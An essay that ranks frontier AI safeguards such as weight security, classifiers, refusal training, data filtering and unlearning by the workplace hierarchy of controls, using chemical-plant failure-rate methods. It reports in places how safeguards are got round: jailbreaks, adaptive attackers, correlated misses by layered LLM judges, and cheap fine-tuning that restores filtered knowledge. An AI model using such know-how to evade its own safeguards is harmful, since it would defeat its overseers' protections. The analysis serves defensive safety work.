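# Ranking frontier AI safety measures by the occupational hierarchy of controls

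## The hierarchy of controls and how AI safeguards are sorted by it

The hierarchy of controls ranks the protective measures that safety professionals use against workplace hazards. Measures that remove the hazard are at the top. Rules, training and protective clothing, which help only as long as people behave as planned, are at the bottom. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish their own safeguards, from locked-down servers to rules for customers. Readers of these commitments, like factory inspectors, have to judge which measures will work.

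### The five levels

The usual American version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the workplace safety institute inside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives its five levels in order of preference:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard at its source.
2. Substitution: replace it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls: keep the hazard from reaching people, with barriers, ventilation or changes to equipment.
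4. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter.
5. Personal protective equipment: put gloves, goggles, hard hats or respirators on the worker.

*The Hierarchy of Controls*, an article in the trade magazine *Safety+Health*, begins with an accident in a chemical plant, where a hazardous substance splashes an operator who is taking a sample. The investigators focus on training, protective equipment and the sampling station, and overlook the simpler question of whether the operator needed to take the sample at all.

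Suppose a chemical splashes an operator who is taking a sample for a plant's laboratory. If nobody uses the laboratory result, the plant can stop sampling, so the splash cannot happen again (elimination). If the plant needs the result, it might switch to a milder chemical, so that a splash stings instead of burning (substitution). If the process works only with the original chemical, an engineer can fit a closed port that fills a sealed bottle, so the liquid never meets the open air (an engineering control). Failing that, the plant can write a sampling procedure, train its operators in it and cut the number of samples per shift (administrative controls). Last, it can hand out face shields and gloves (personal protective equipment).

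CDC prefers the upper three levels because they work "without significant human interaction". A sealed bottle protects a tired operator as well as an alert one, while a procedure protects only an operator who follows it, and a face shield only one who wears it. The best engineering controls are part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, require little of the user, prevent users from tampering with them, and do not make the work harder. The last trait is important because workers may prop open a guard that slows them down.

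Elimination and substitution are the hardest measures to add to a process that is already running, but they may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. Johnson (2024) points out in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* that NIOSH's pyramid is only one version of a flexible idea. She also ranks warnings, procedures and protective equipment last for reliability, because they depend on what workers do.

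### Where the ranking came from

The hierarchy of controls developed in trades where workers breathed dust. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces it to 1938, when a commentary on the national standard for protective equipment argued that in granite cutting, removing dust with an exhaust system was better than letting it fill the air and giving workers masks. The commentary was advice; the standard itself required no particular order. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defence. A 1969 standard made clean air the "primary objective" and told employers to achieve it by engineering as far as feasible. Two years later, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) copied that paragraph word for word into federal regulation. For injuries rather than diseases, the National Safety Council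 drew up a similar list: eliminate the hazard, guard it, train people, give them equipment.

OTA favours engineering controls mainly because they are reliable. They run continuously without supervision, and instruments can measure how well they work. Checking a worker's mask, by contrast, shows only how the worker wears it while being watched. Controlling a hazard near its source also allows for a backup. If an enclosed process leaks, the worker can still put on a respirator, but a worker whose main defence is a respirator has no backup if it fails.

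Controls at the upper levels can still fail. A ventilation system stops removing fumes when its fan stops. Substitutes can also be hazardous. Industry used carbon tetrachloride in place of petroleum naphtha, but it proved toxic, and some of the solvents that replaced it later came under suspicion too.

Opponents of the ranking mostly objected to its cost. OSHA estimated that one group of industries would spend nearly $130 million a year to meet the lead standard with engineering controls, compared with about $78 million with respirators. When the agency reopened the question in 1983, employers asked for the freedom to choose their controls, and unions opposed any change. OTA observed that nearly every safety professional in such proceedings endorsed the ranking, regardless of employer, but many argued that it did not apply to their own industry.

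OTA judged the ranking well founded, but it relied more on professional experience than on measurement. Researchers can also count injuries with and without a given measure. They often report the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of injury with the measure divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 means fewer injuries. If 10 workers are hurt and 100 unhurt on guarded machines (odds of 0.1), and 20 are hurt and 100 unhurt on unguarded ones (odds of 0.2), the odds ratio is 0.5.

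### Three steps for designers

Product designers use a shorter version of the hierarchy. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is the international guide for committees that write safety into technical standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and ranks three ways to reduce risk, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. Inherently safe design means changing the product itself to eliminate hazards or reduce risks, so it covers both elimination and substitution in NIOSH's hierarchy. Guards and protective devices correspond to engineering controls, and information for users corresponds to administrative controls.

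Guide 51 ranks design above guards, and guards above information for users. It reasons that protection built into the product is likely to last, while experience has shown that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated", and users may not follow instructions. It therefore does not allow information to replace design or guards.

Guide 51 makes two other points relevant to AI. Designers must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can cause. Risk is also often easier to control in a workplace, where an employer can train people and require equipment, than in a home or a public place. An AI company's customers are much more like the public than like a workforce, because the company cannot require them to train or supervise them in person. This is some reason to expect rules and warnings to be less effective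 for AI than in a factory.

### What AI companies have to protect, and how

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as any in existence. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model outside its maker's control. The hazard, in Guide 51's sense, is what such a model can do or help someone do. Company policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

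A safety framework is a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Typically, the company sets a capability threshold, tests whether a model reaches it, and commits to protecting the model more strongly if it does. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework and identified nine recurring elements.

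| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations (measures against misuse of a released model) | 12 |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
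| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Only weight security and deployment mitigations put a barrier between the hazard and the people it might harm. The other seven elements describe the testing, decision-making, reporting and revising that staff and executives will do.

The safeguards fall into roughly eight kinds. A company can keep hazardous material out of the training data and protect the model's weights from theft. It can train the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training) and add classifiers, separate models that block dangerous inputs or outputs. It can isolate models during training and tests, prohibit customers from using them for certain purposes, and set procedures for its own staff. It can promise to pause training or withhold a model. It can also be subject to laws, inspections and outside audits.

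### Earlier attempts to sort AI safeguards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from Guide 51's order and arranges mitigations by the level at which they act: the training data, then the model, then the system of monitors and filters around it, and finally the wider ecosystem. The paper likens data filtering to inherently safe design because filtering intervenes before a dangerous ability has formed, but it is cautious about the comparison. Emerging evidence suggests that filtering can robustly keep knowledge of complex scientific subjects out of a model, but is less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It is therefore doubtful that a measure's place in the order shows how effective it is.

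Ziosi and colleagues exclude security, and with it the locked server, which is perhaps the closest thing in AI to a guard on a factory machine. Their order also follows only one of two ideas that the factory ranking combines. OTA's principle was to control a hazard as close to its source as possible, whereas CDC stresses independence from human behaviour. The choice between these ideas hardly matters for the chemical plant, but it matters a good deal for AI. Refusal training is inside the model, very close to the source, yet a user who finds the right wording (a jailbreak) can get round it. The locked server is outside the model, and nothing a user types can unlock it.

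In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety assurance, the discipline of arguing from evidence that an aircraft or a reactor is acceptably safe. They criticize AI developers for testing a finished model and calling it safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one step among many. In their scheme, a developer first tries to eliminate a hazard and reduces the risk only where elimination fails.

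One example is a model that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In this analysis, that ability comes from the pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns, and there is too much of it to design the hazard out completely. The developer then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. Because this is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept that the feedback training also makes the model more inclined to flatter its users.

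Feakins and colleagues give up on elimination in one sentence at the start of their example, and this is its weak point. The evidence on complex subjects that Ziosi and colleagues cite makes this look premature. If filtering can remove enough of the knowledge that matters for weapons, the example starts one level too low in the hierarchy.

Other schemes use no tiers. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) ranked remedies for the dangers of code-writing models by feasibility, separating those that developers could build at once from those that needed long-term work. The paper concedes that the readily available remedies do not reflect the severity of the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists its example mitigations alphabetically and favors layering them, because current techniques have flaws but several together can protect much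 better than one. This reasoning is sound, but layers help most when they fail for different reasons, and three rules that all depend on the same hurried employee are likely to fail together.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, limited its June 2025 report on mitigations to measures in the model and the system around it, leaving out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. So neither the Forum nor Ziosi and colleagues ranked safeguards such as a locked server and a staff rule on the same scale.

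A more basic objection comes from another branch of safety engineering. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between components, people and organisations. Its premise is that an analyst who studies the parts of a complex system separately will miss failures that arise between them. This objection applies to any scheme that grades safeguards one at a time, and ranking safeguards cannot fully overcome it. But a ranking can show how far each safeguard depends on people, which an analyst of interactions also needs to know.

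*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a project based at MIT, sorts 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 into four categories but does not rank them. Operational processes such as testing and monitoring account for 36%, governance and oversight for 30%, transparency and accountability for 21%, and technical and security measures for 12%. The other 2% fit none of the four categories (figures are rounded).

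Barely one proposal in eight is technical, so this literature appears to lean heavily on the lower levels of the hierarchy. However, the categories do not match the hierarchy's levels. Data governance, for example, falls under operational processes, but some of it, such as removing harmful content, may count as elimination. Two government documents, one American and one British, supply 373 of the 831 entries. Saeri and colleagues recorded proposals without assessing how well they work or how widely they have been adopted.

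### A test for sorting safeguards

To place a safeguard by its dependence on people, it is enough to ask three things about it:

1. Does it remove the hazard, or block it?
2. Does it work without anyone deciding to apply it?
3. Who can switch it off?

Elimination removes a dangerous ability or prevents it from forming. Substitution offers a less dangerous model in place of a more dangerous one. An engineering control leaves the ability in place but puts a technical barrier between it and the people who might misuse it or be harmed by it. An administrative control only tells people what to do. Protective equipment has almost no counterpart among AI companies' own safeguards. The closest equivalent is a defence that potential victims set up themselves, such as a hospital patching its computers.

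A control is passive if it works without anyone having to make a decision, and active otherwise. The sealed bottle is passive, and so is a classifier that checks every request automatically. Many AI safeguards combine the two. For example, a monitor flags a suspicious conversation, and an employee then decides whether to close the account. Monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, and its value depends on whether a timely response follows. A combined safeguard like this should be ranked by its human step, however sophisticated the automatic part, because it provides no protection until somebody acts.

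How easily people can disable a safeguard matters more for AI than in a chemical plant. A plant operator wants to be protected from splashes, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep trying to get past its safeguards. The people who might disable an AI safeguard include users, thieves who have copied the weights, individual employees and the company's own leadership. A safeguard should rank higher within its level when fewer of these people can disable it and when it is harder to disable unnoticed.

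Data filtering ranks high when it works because it removes the hazard, requires no decisions after training, and can be undone only by someone able to train the model further. A usage policy ranks low because it doesn't block anything and any user can ignore it.

### Safeguards and commitments

A safeguard is a measure such as a locked server or a filter. A commitment is a company's published promise to have, keep or apply such a measure. They need separate ranks because a promise to maintain an engineering control is itself administrative.

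OTA praised the reliability of engineering controls "once installed and adequately maintained". An exhaust hood is an engineering control, but the schedule for maintaining its fan is an administrative one. The same distinction applies to the security of model weights, which eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed include. However well the servers are protected, the commitment in the framework is an administrative control, because it is a rule that the company has made for itself and can rewrite. All twelve frameworks provide for updates.

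Lists of AI safeguards often present different kinds of measures as though they were the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, lists access controls, continuous monitoring and if-then commitments together as examples of risk mitigation. Access controls are a barrier, monitoring is an activity, and if-then commitments are promises to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability.

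Safeguards differ in how much they depend on a company keeping its promise. If a company filters its data and trains a model on what is left, a later change of policy will not restore the missing knowledge to that model, though the company could train its next model on unfiltered data. A classifier protects people only while the company keeps running it. A promise to halt development is a purely administrative control because it consists only of the commitment.

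How firmly a commitment is worded also matters. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI writes that it does "not deploy" models above a certain threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The law can make such commitments more binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so breaking a commitment may also break the law. But a statute is still a rule, and someone has to check that companies follow it. OSHA's inspectors had this problem with respirators, because they visited seldom and could not tell from the masks they saw that day what workers wore on other days. Similarly, an outsider with access can test whether a classifier blocks a given request today, but not whether the company will still be running it next year.

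## Failure rates assigned to barriers and to people

Chemical engineers estimate how often a particular valve or operator will fail to stop a problem in the plant. They call this the safeguard's probability of failure on demand. A value of 0.1 means the safeguard fails one time in ten when needed. Because the same scale covers machines and people, it gives a rough idea of how far apart the levels of the hierarchy are.

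### How layer of protection analysis works

Chemical plants combine these probabilities in layer of protection analysis, a method that grew out of company practice in the 1990s. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces the first book on it, published in 2001, to a 1997 conference. Until then, teams of experts had mostly ranked risks by judgement, and similar hazards could get quite different ranks. The method is now among the most common risk tools in the industry, according to *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* (Kazarians and Busby, 2018). California requires its oil refineries to use it or a similar method.

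The analysis takes one accident at a time, such as a petrol tank overflowing.

1. Managers set a target. In Kazarians and Busby's example, an accident that kills one person should happen less than once in 10,000 years.
2. A team estimates how often the triggering event occurs. A typical figure for the failure of a control loop, the automatic regulator that keeps a tank's level steady, is once in ten years.
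3. The team adjusts for circumstances, such as the share of the year that the tank is in use, or the chance that someone is standing nearby.
4. It lists the safeguards that could stop the accident and gives each one a probability of failure on demand.
5. It multiplies everything together and compares the result with the target.

In symbols, with *f* for the yearly frequency of the triggering event, *m* for the adjustments and *p* for the failure probability of each layer:

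accident frequency = *f* × *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ …

If the result is a hundred times the target, the plant needs a further safeguard that fails at most one time in a hundred.

### The published values

Most analysts take their failure probabilities from a list. Kazarians and Busby reproduce these from the industry's 2015 guidelines:

| Layer | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Check valve (lets fluid flow one way only) | 0.1 |
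| Safety interlock (automatic shutdown or lockout) | 0.1 |
| Spring-operated relief valve | 0.01 |
| Two spring-operated relief valves | 0.001 |
| Human response to an abnormal condition | 0.1 |

An ordinary control loop also gets a failure probability of 0.1, if its own failure did not cause the problem. Automatic shutdown systems can be more reliable than the interlock in the table if engineers design and maintain them to a stated safety integrity level. A plant that needs a failure probability of 0.01 can specify a system built to achieve it.

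The failure rates come from industry records, manufacturers' data and plants' own experience. Company headquarters usually issue a standard list, and analysts must justify any departure from it. Analysts also round the rates up to the next power of ten, so a device that has failed 7% of the time is recorded as 0.1. The figures are therefore better treated as rough categories than as precise measurements.

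On these grades, a person answering an alarm is as reliable as a basic interlock. The check valve, the closest entry in the table to a purely passive barrier (walls and dikes are not listed), is no more reliable than either. Hardware has the advantage that engineers can improve it, for example by adding a second relief valve, which cuts the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.001. Two fully independent valves would reach 0.0001, so the published value allows for causes that disable both. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts operator failure at 0.1 per demand in a well-designed system and at 0.01 at best, which requires exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

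A classifier that checks every request automatically is passive in the sense that nobody has to decide to use it, but process engineers use the word more narrowly. They call a device "active" if it has to detect a problem and then act on it, even if no person is involved, so they would call the classifier active. The engineers' usage is helpful here as a reminder that a fault in such a device can go unnoticed until somebody tests it. HSE warns that when a system can diagnose few of its own faults, its reliability depends critically on how often staff test it.

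### Human error rates

Failing to answer an alarm is only one kind of human error. People also skip steps in procedures, and the standard estimates for this come from a handbook of human reliability written for the American nuclear industry. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, reproduce its figures for the chance of omitting any one step:

| How staff use the written procedure | Chance of omitting a step |
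|---|---|
| Checklist of up to 10 items, ticked off correctly | 0.001 |
| Longer checklist, ticked off correctly | 0.003 |
| Up to 10 items, with no ticking off or done wrongly | 0.003 |
| More than 10 items, with no ticking off or done wrongly | 0.01 |
| Procedure exists but staff do not use it | 0.05 |

Only some of the handbook's sources were empirical, and its figures assume a clear and accurate procedure, rested staff and practice at least once a year. Bridges and Clark think few chemical plants meet all these conditions, and a serious lapse in one can multiply the error rate by 3 to 50. They estimate that the error rate was about 0.2 per step during the start-up that preceded the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery.

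One company's recorded error rate falls within the handbook's range. Over six years it started up four process units 17 times in total, using procedures of 46 to 71 steps, and recorded seven errors in 983 steps, or 0.0071 per step. Because each start-up has so many steps, that rate amounts to about two errors in every five start-ups. Four of the seven errors could have led to an accident.

Drills gave better results. At three chemical companies in Texas, Canada and Malaysia, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. In all 98 drills in Bridges and Clark's sample, the operator succeeded within the time allowed. If the drills are comparable, this is good evidence that the true failure rate is below about 3%. Bridges and Clark recommend doubling the rate for the stress of a real emergency, which gives about 6%, so the standard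 failure probability of 0.1 still looks safe. But the card told operators that there was an alarm, so the drills did not test whether they would have noticed it.

An operator is usually assigned the 0.1 failure probability only if they have at least 20 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and finish responding. The response must also be in writing, and the operator must have trained for it and practised it. If a step is missing from the procedure or the training, Bridges and Clark assume that people will get it wrong every time. An emergency procedure that has never been drilled would therefore have a failure probability of 1, the same as having no procedure.

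### What counts as a layer

Equipment also has to qualify as a safeguard. At a minimum, it must be effective, independent and auditable. It is effective if it can prevent the accident on its own and in time. It is independent if neither the triggering event nor the failure of another layer can disable it. It is auditable if someone can check that it works. The industry has since expanded the list to seven conditions, including that the plant restrict who can alter the safeguard's settings and that it review and document every modification.

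Independence takes the most argument to establish. As the consultancy Primatech points out, it depends on the scenario, so a safeguard may count against one accident and not another. A high-level alarm is a good defence against an operator forgetting to close a valve, but it gives no protection if the accident begins with the failure of the level sensor it reads. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014), analysts typically leave auditability aside, and often nobody considers it until an auditor has to check it.

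Bridges and Clark apply the independence condition strictly to people. When one member of a workgroup makes the mistake that starts an accident, they give no credit to anyone else in the group, including the supervisor, because colleagues quickly come to trust each other. A second signature from a colleague in the same group may therefore earn no credit, whereas a second relief valve earns a factor of ten on the published list. Even maintenance and operations staff usually count as a single group. Outside checkers count only if they share no staff with the group, have an incentive to find and report mistakes, and can show from audits that they check independently.

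### How a shared cause undoes layering

Suppose that a dangerous event happens once a year and that three layers stand between it and an accident. The first two each fail 0.1 of the time and the third fails 0.01 of the time. If they are independent, the accident frequency is

1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. Now suppose that the first two layers run off the same power supply and always fail together. Whenever the first has failed, the second has too, so it contributes nothing:

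1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

That is one accident in 1,000 years. Each layer is as reliable as before, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would find no difference.

A rarer shared cause can increase the risk as much if it affects every layer. If the three layers are otherwise independent, but something such as a botched maintenance job disables all of them once in every 1,000 demands, the accident frequency rises to about 0.0011 a year, eleven times the original figure. Adding a fourth and a fifth layer would hardly help if the same job could disable them, because the frequency would still be at least 0.001 a year.

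Between full independence and complete coupling, the chance that two layers fail together depends on the correlation between their failures, ρ:

*p*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If both probabilities are 0.1, this comes to 0.01 when ρ is 0 and 0.1 when ρ is 1, as in the two cases above.

HSE lists power, buildings, cable routes, maintenance procedures and personnel among the things that layers may share. Its remedies are to separate the layers physically and to use different technologies, so that a fault in one design does not recur in the other.

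Analysts often get this wrong in practice. After a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded, fuel companies sent the regulator layer of protection analyses of their own tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them closely. Most used some inappropriate or highly uncertain data. Some treated dependencies inconsistently, or split a triggering event into several small errors and multiplied their probabilities as though the errors were independent, which can make an accident look far rarer than it is. Human factors dominated many of the estimates in all seven. At one site the overfill alarm was wired separately from the level gauges, but somebody at the jetty still had to hear it and contact the ship and the site staff, who would then stop the pumps and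 close the valves.

The method is even harder to apply to deliberate attacks, because one intruder may target several layers at once. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) therefore uses a joint failure probability for a plant's control system and safety system, each of which can fail through a physical fault or a cyberattack.

### Putting a number on an AI safeguard

AI developers also rely on layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles. The principle rests on the multiplication above, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

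To estimate how much protection an AI safeguard provides, a company would first have to define a demand, such as one person's attempt to get help with a pathogen, and estimate how many occur. That number could be very different from a chemical plant's. If people made 10,000 such attempts a year, a classifier that failed on 1% of them would let 100 through. The company would also need a sample of realistic attempts and a clear definition of failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests with no failures, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. The company would have to test the layers both separately and together, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the safeguard changed.

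An automatic safeguard can be tested many times, but making the tests representative is much harder because attackers adapt to the safeguards they meet. Safety engineers were wary of failure rates for software long before language models. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) cites an American military standard under which the failure probability of a software function cannot be based on historical data. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that AI capabilities advance so quickly that past failures may be a poor guide to future ones.

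A failure probability is also of little use without a target to compare it with. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers state the level of risk they will accept and derive from it a measurable threshold that their safeguards must meet. One example it gives of an acceptable level is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly set such a limit. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the remaining risk from safeguard tests, combining data on how hard the safeguards are to bypass with expert estimates of who might try.

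Two papers from 2026 measured how AI safeguards fail in combination. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the gates that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The others were "judges", language models that read the action and give a verdict. On 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, the results for two of the pairings were:

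| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge behaved like independent layers, but the two judges missed nearly five times as many actions together as independence would predict. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Under the stricter scoring, which counts a referral to a human as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. The median correlation between judges was 0.43. If the first two layers in the worked example were that correlated, the plant could expect an accident about every 2,000 years instead of every 10,000.

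Testing the gates one at a time would have hidden the overlap in their failures. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through. It is less clear why the judges fail together. Some actions are hard to recognise as dangerous, and Yang could not separate that effect from flaws that the models share. Coding shows a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models in which a majority vote among five programs, each written by a different model, achieved less than half the gain in reliability that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

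Yang's test included no attacker who adapted to the gates. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, included such an attacker in their test of seven safeguards around a small open model. They could not show that any pair failed independently. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than the separate measurements implied. The strongest safeguard, a classifier, let through 3% of one automated attacker's attempts and 19% of another's, so even its individual failure rate depended partly on the attacker.

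A plant engineer could not use either set of figures directly in a formula, because the rates depend on the test set. Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of dangerous actions overall, but 52.9% in a collection from areas it was not written to cover. The comparison between pairs is more useful than the rates because it gives a developer a reason to back up a language model with a fixed rule before adding a second language model, at least where nobody is trying to evade both.

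Yang's experiment also had a problem that the plant's condition on documenting changes is meant to prevent. For 50 of one judge's 112 batches of cases, the provider supplied a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered each call.

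## Removing hazardous material from training data

Data filtering means removing documents about a dangerous subject from the text that a model learns from. It is the closest that AI safeguards come to elimination, because no wording of a request can draw out knowledge the model never learned. But filtering may be easy to undo. Researchers estimate that putting the knowledge back can cost less than $100.

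### How filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter in enough detail to follow step by step.

1. They chose a subject to remove. Theirs was biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so that they could publish their results.
2. A language model went through 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their characteristic terms. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the work, puts the list at about 6,000 terms.
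3. A plain text search looked for those terms in more than 400 million training documents. About nine in ten contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
4. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled examples, scored the remaining documents. The team discarded those above a set threshold.
5. The team trained a new model from scratch on what was left, repeating a little of the text to keep the total amount the same.

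Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and discard every document that contains two or more of the terms.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The strict filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase.

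The standard multiple-choice test can overstate a model's hazardous knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

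They then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those methods but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

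O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a dataset and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the same models and dispute that the missing knowledge explains their resistance at all.

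### Results from other models

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model of undisclosed size. The model's score on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on other tests. Since guessing scores 25%, filtering cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment is weak evidence about models that do well on these questions.

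Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two ways of filtering training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases within documents, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When only words and phrases were removed, the largest model was about as good at medicine as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute thirtyfold. Removing only words and phrases also did less damage to knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field, and both methods became more effective as the models grew.

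Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from biological sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but improved just as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, so the average overstates how broadly the filter worked. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored its performance for at most about $80. These results are directly relevant to released products because the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, chose data filtering as their safeguard.

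Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, and a thief can fine-tune a stolen copy. In these cases, filtering the training data mainly makes the hazard harder to restore. Filtering comes much closer to true elimination when users can only send requests to a model on the company's servers.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result after training. The developer adjusts the finished model until it performs badly on the unwanted subject and normally on everything else. This is far cheaper than training again, but it often makes the knowledge hard to reach without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues' review of earlier work found that attackers could consistently undo such methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and sometimes far fewer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) also warns that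 small datasets may be enough to restore the lost ability.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the filter. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after the finer filter as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after whole documents were removed. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents and found a much larger advantage, though they used a bigger model, a different subject and different methods of comparison.

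Unlearning is comparable to a guard bolted onto a finished machine, which makes it an engineering control, though a fragile one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a company may become overconfident and release a model relying on a safeguard that does not last.

Developers can also use training to weaken a model's knowledge of a subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at medicine. For a model with 1 billion weights, restoring medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Teaching false facts was less successful. O'Brien and colleagues mixed invented biology into the training text and found no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false material often raised the filtered models' scores on real biology.

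### Removing ability and shaping behaviour

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, argue that developers should treat removing dangerous abilities as a separate goal, not a by-product of teaching models to behave well. Good behaviour depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control instead sets limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal.

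One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would not need such limits. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that as long as a model judges requests by their context, people can deceive it about that context. This seems right, and safety engineers prefer a machine guard to a warning sign for the same reason.

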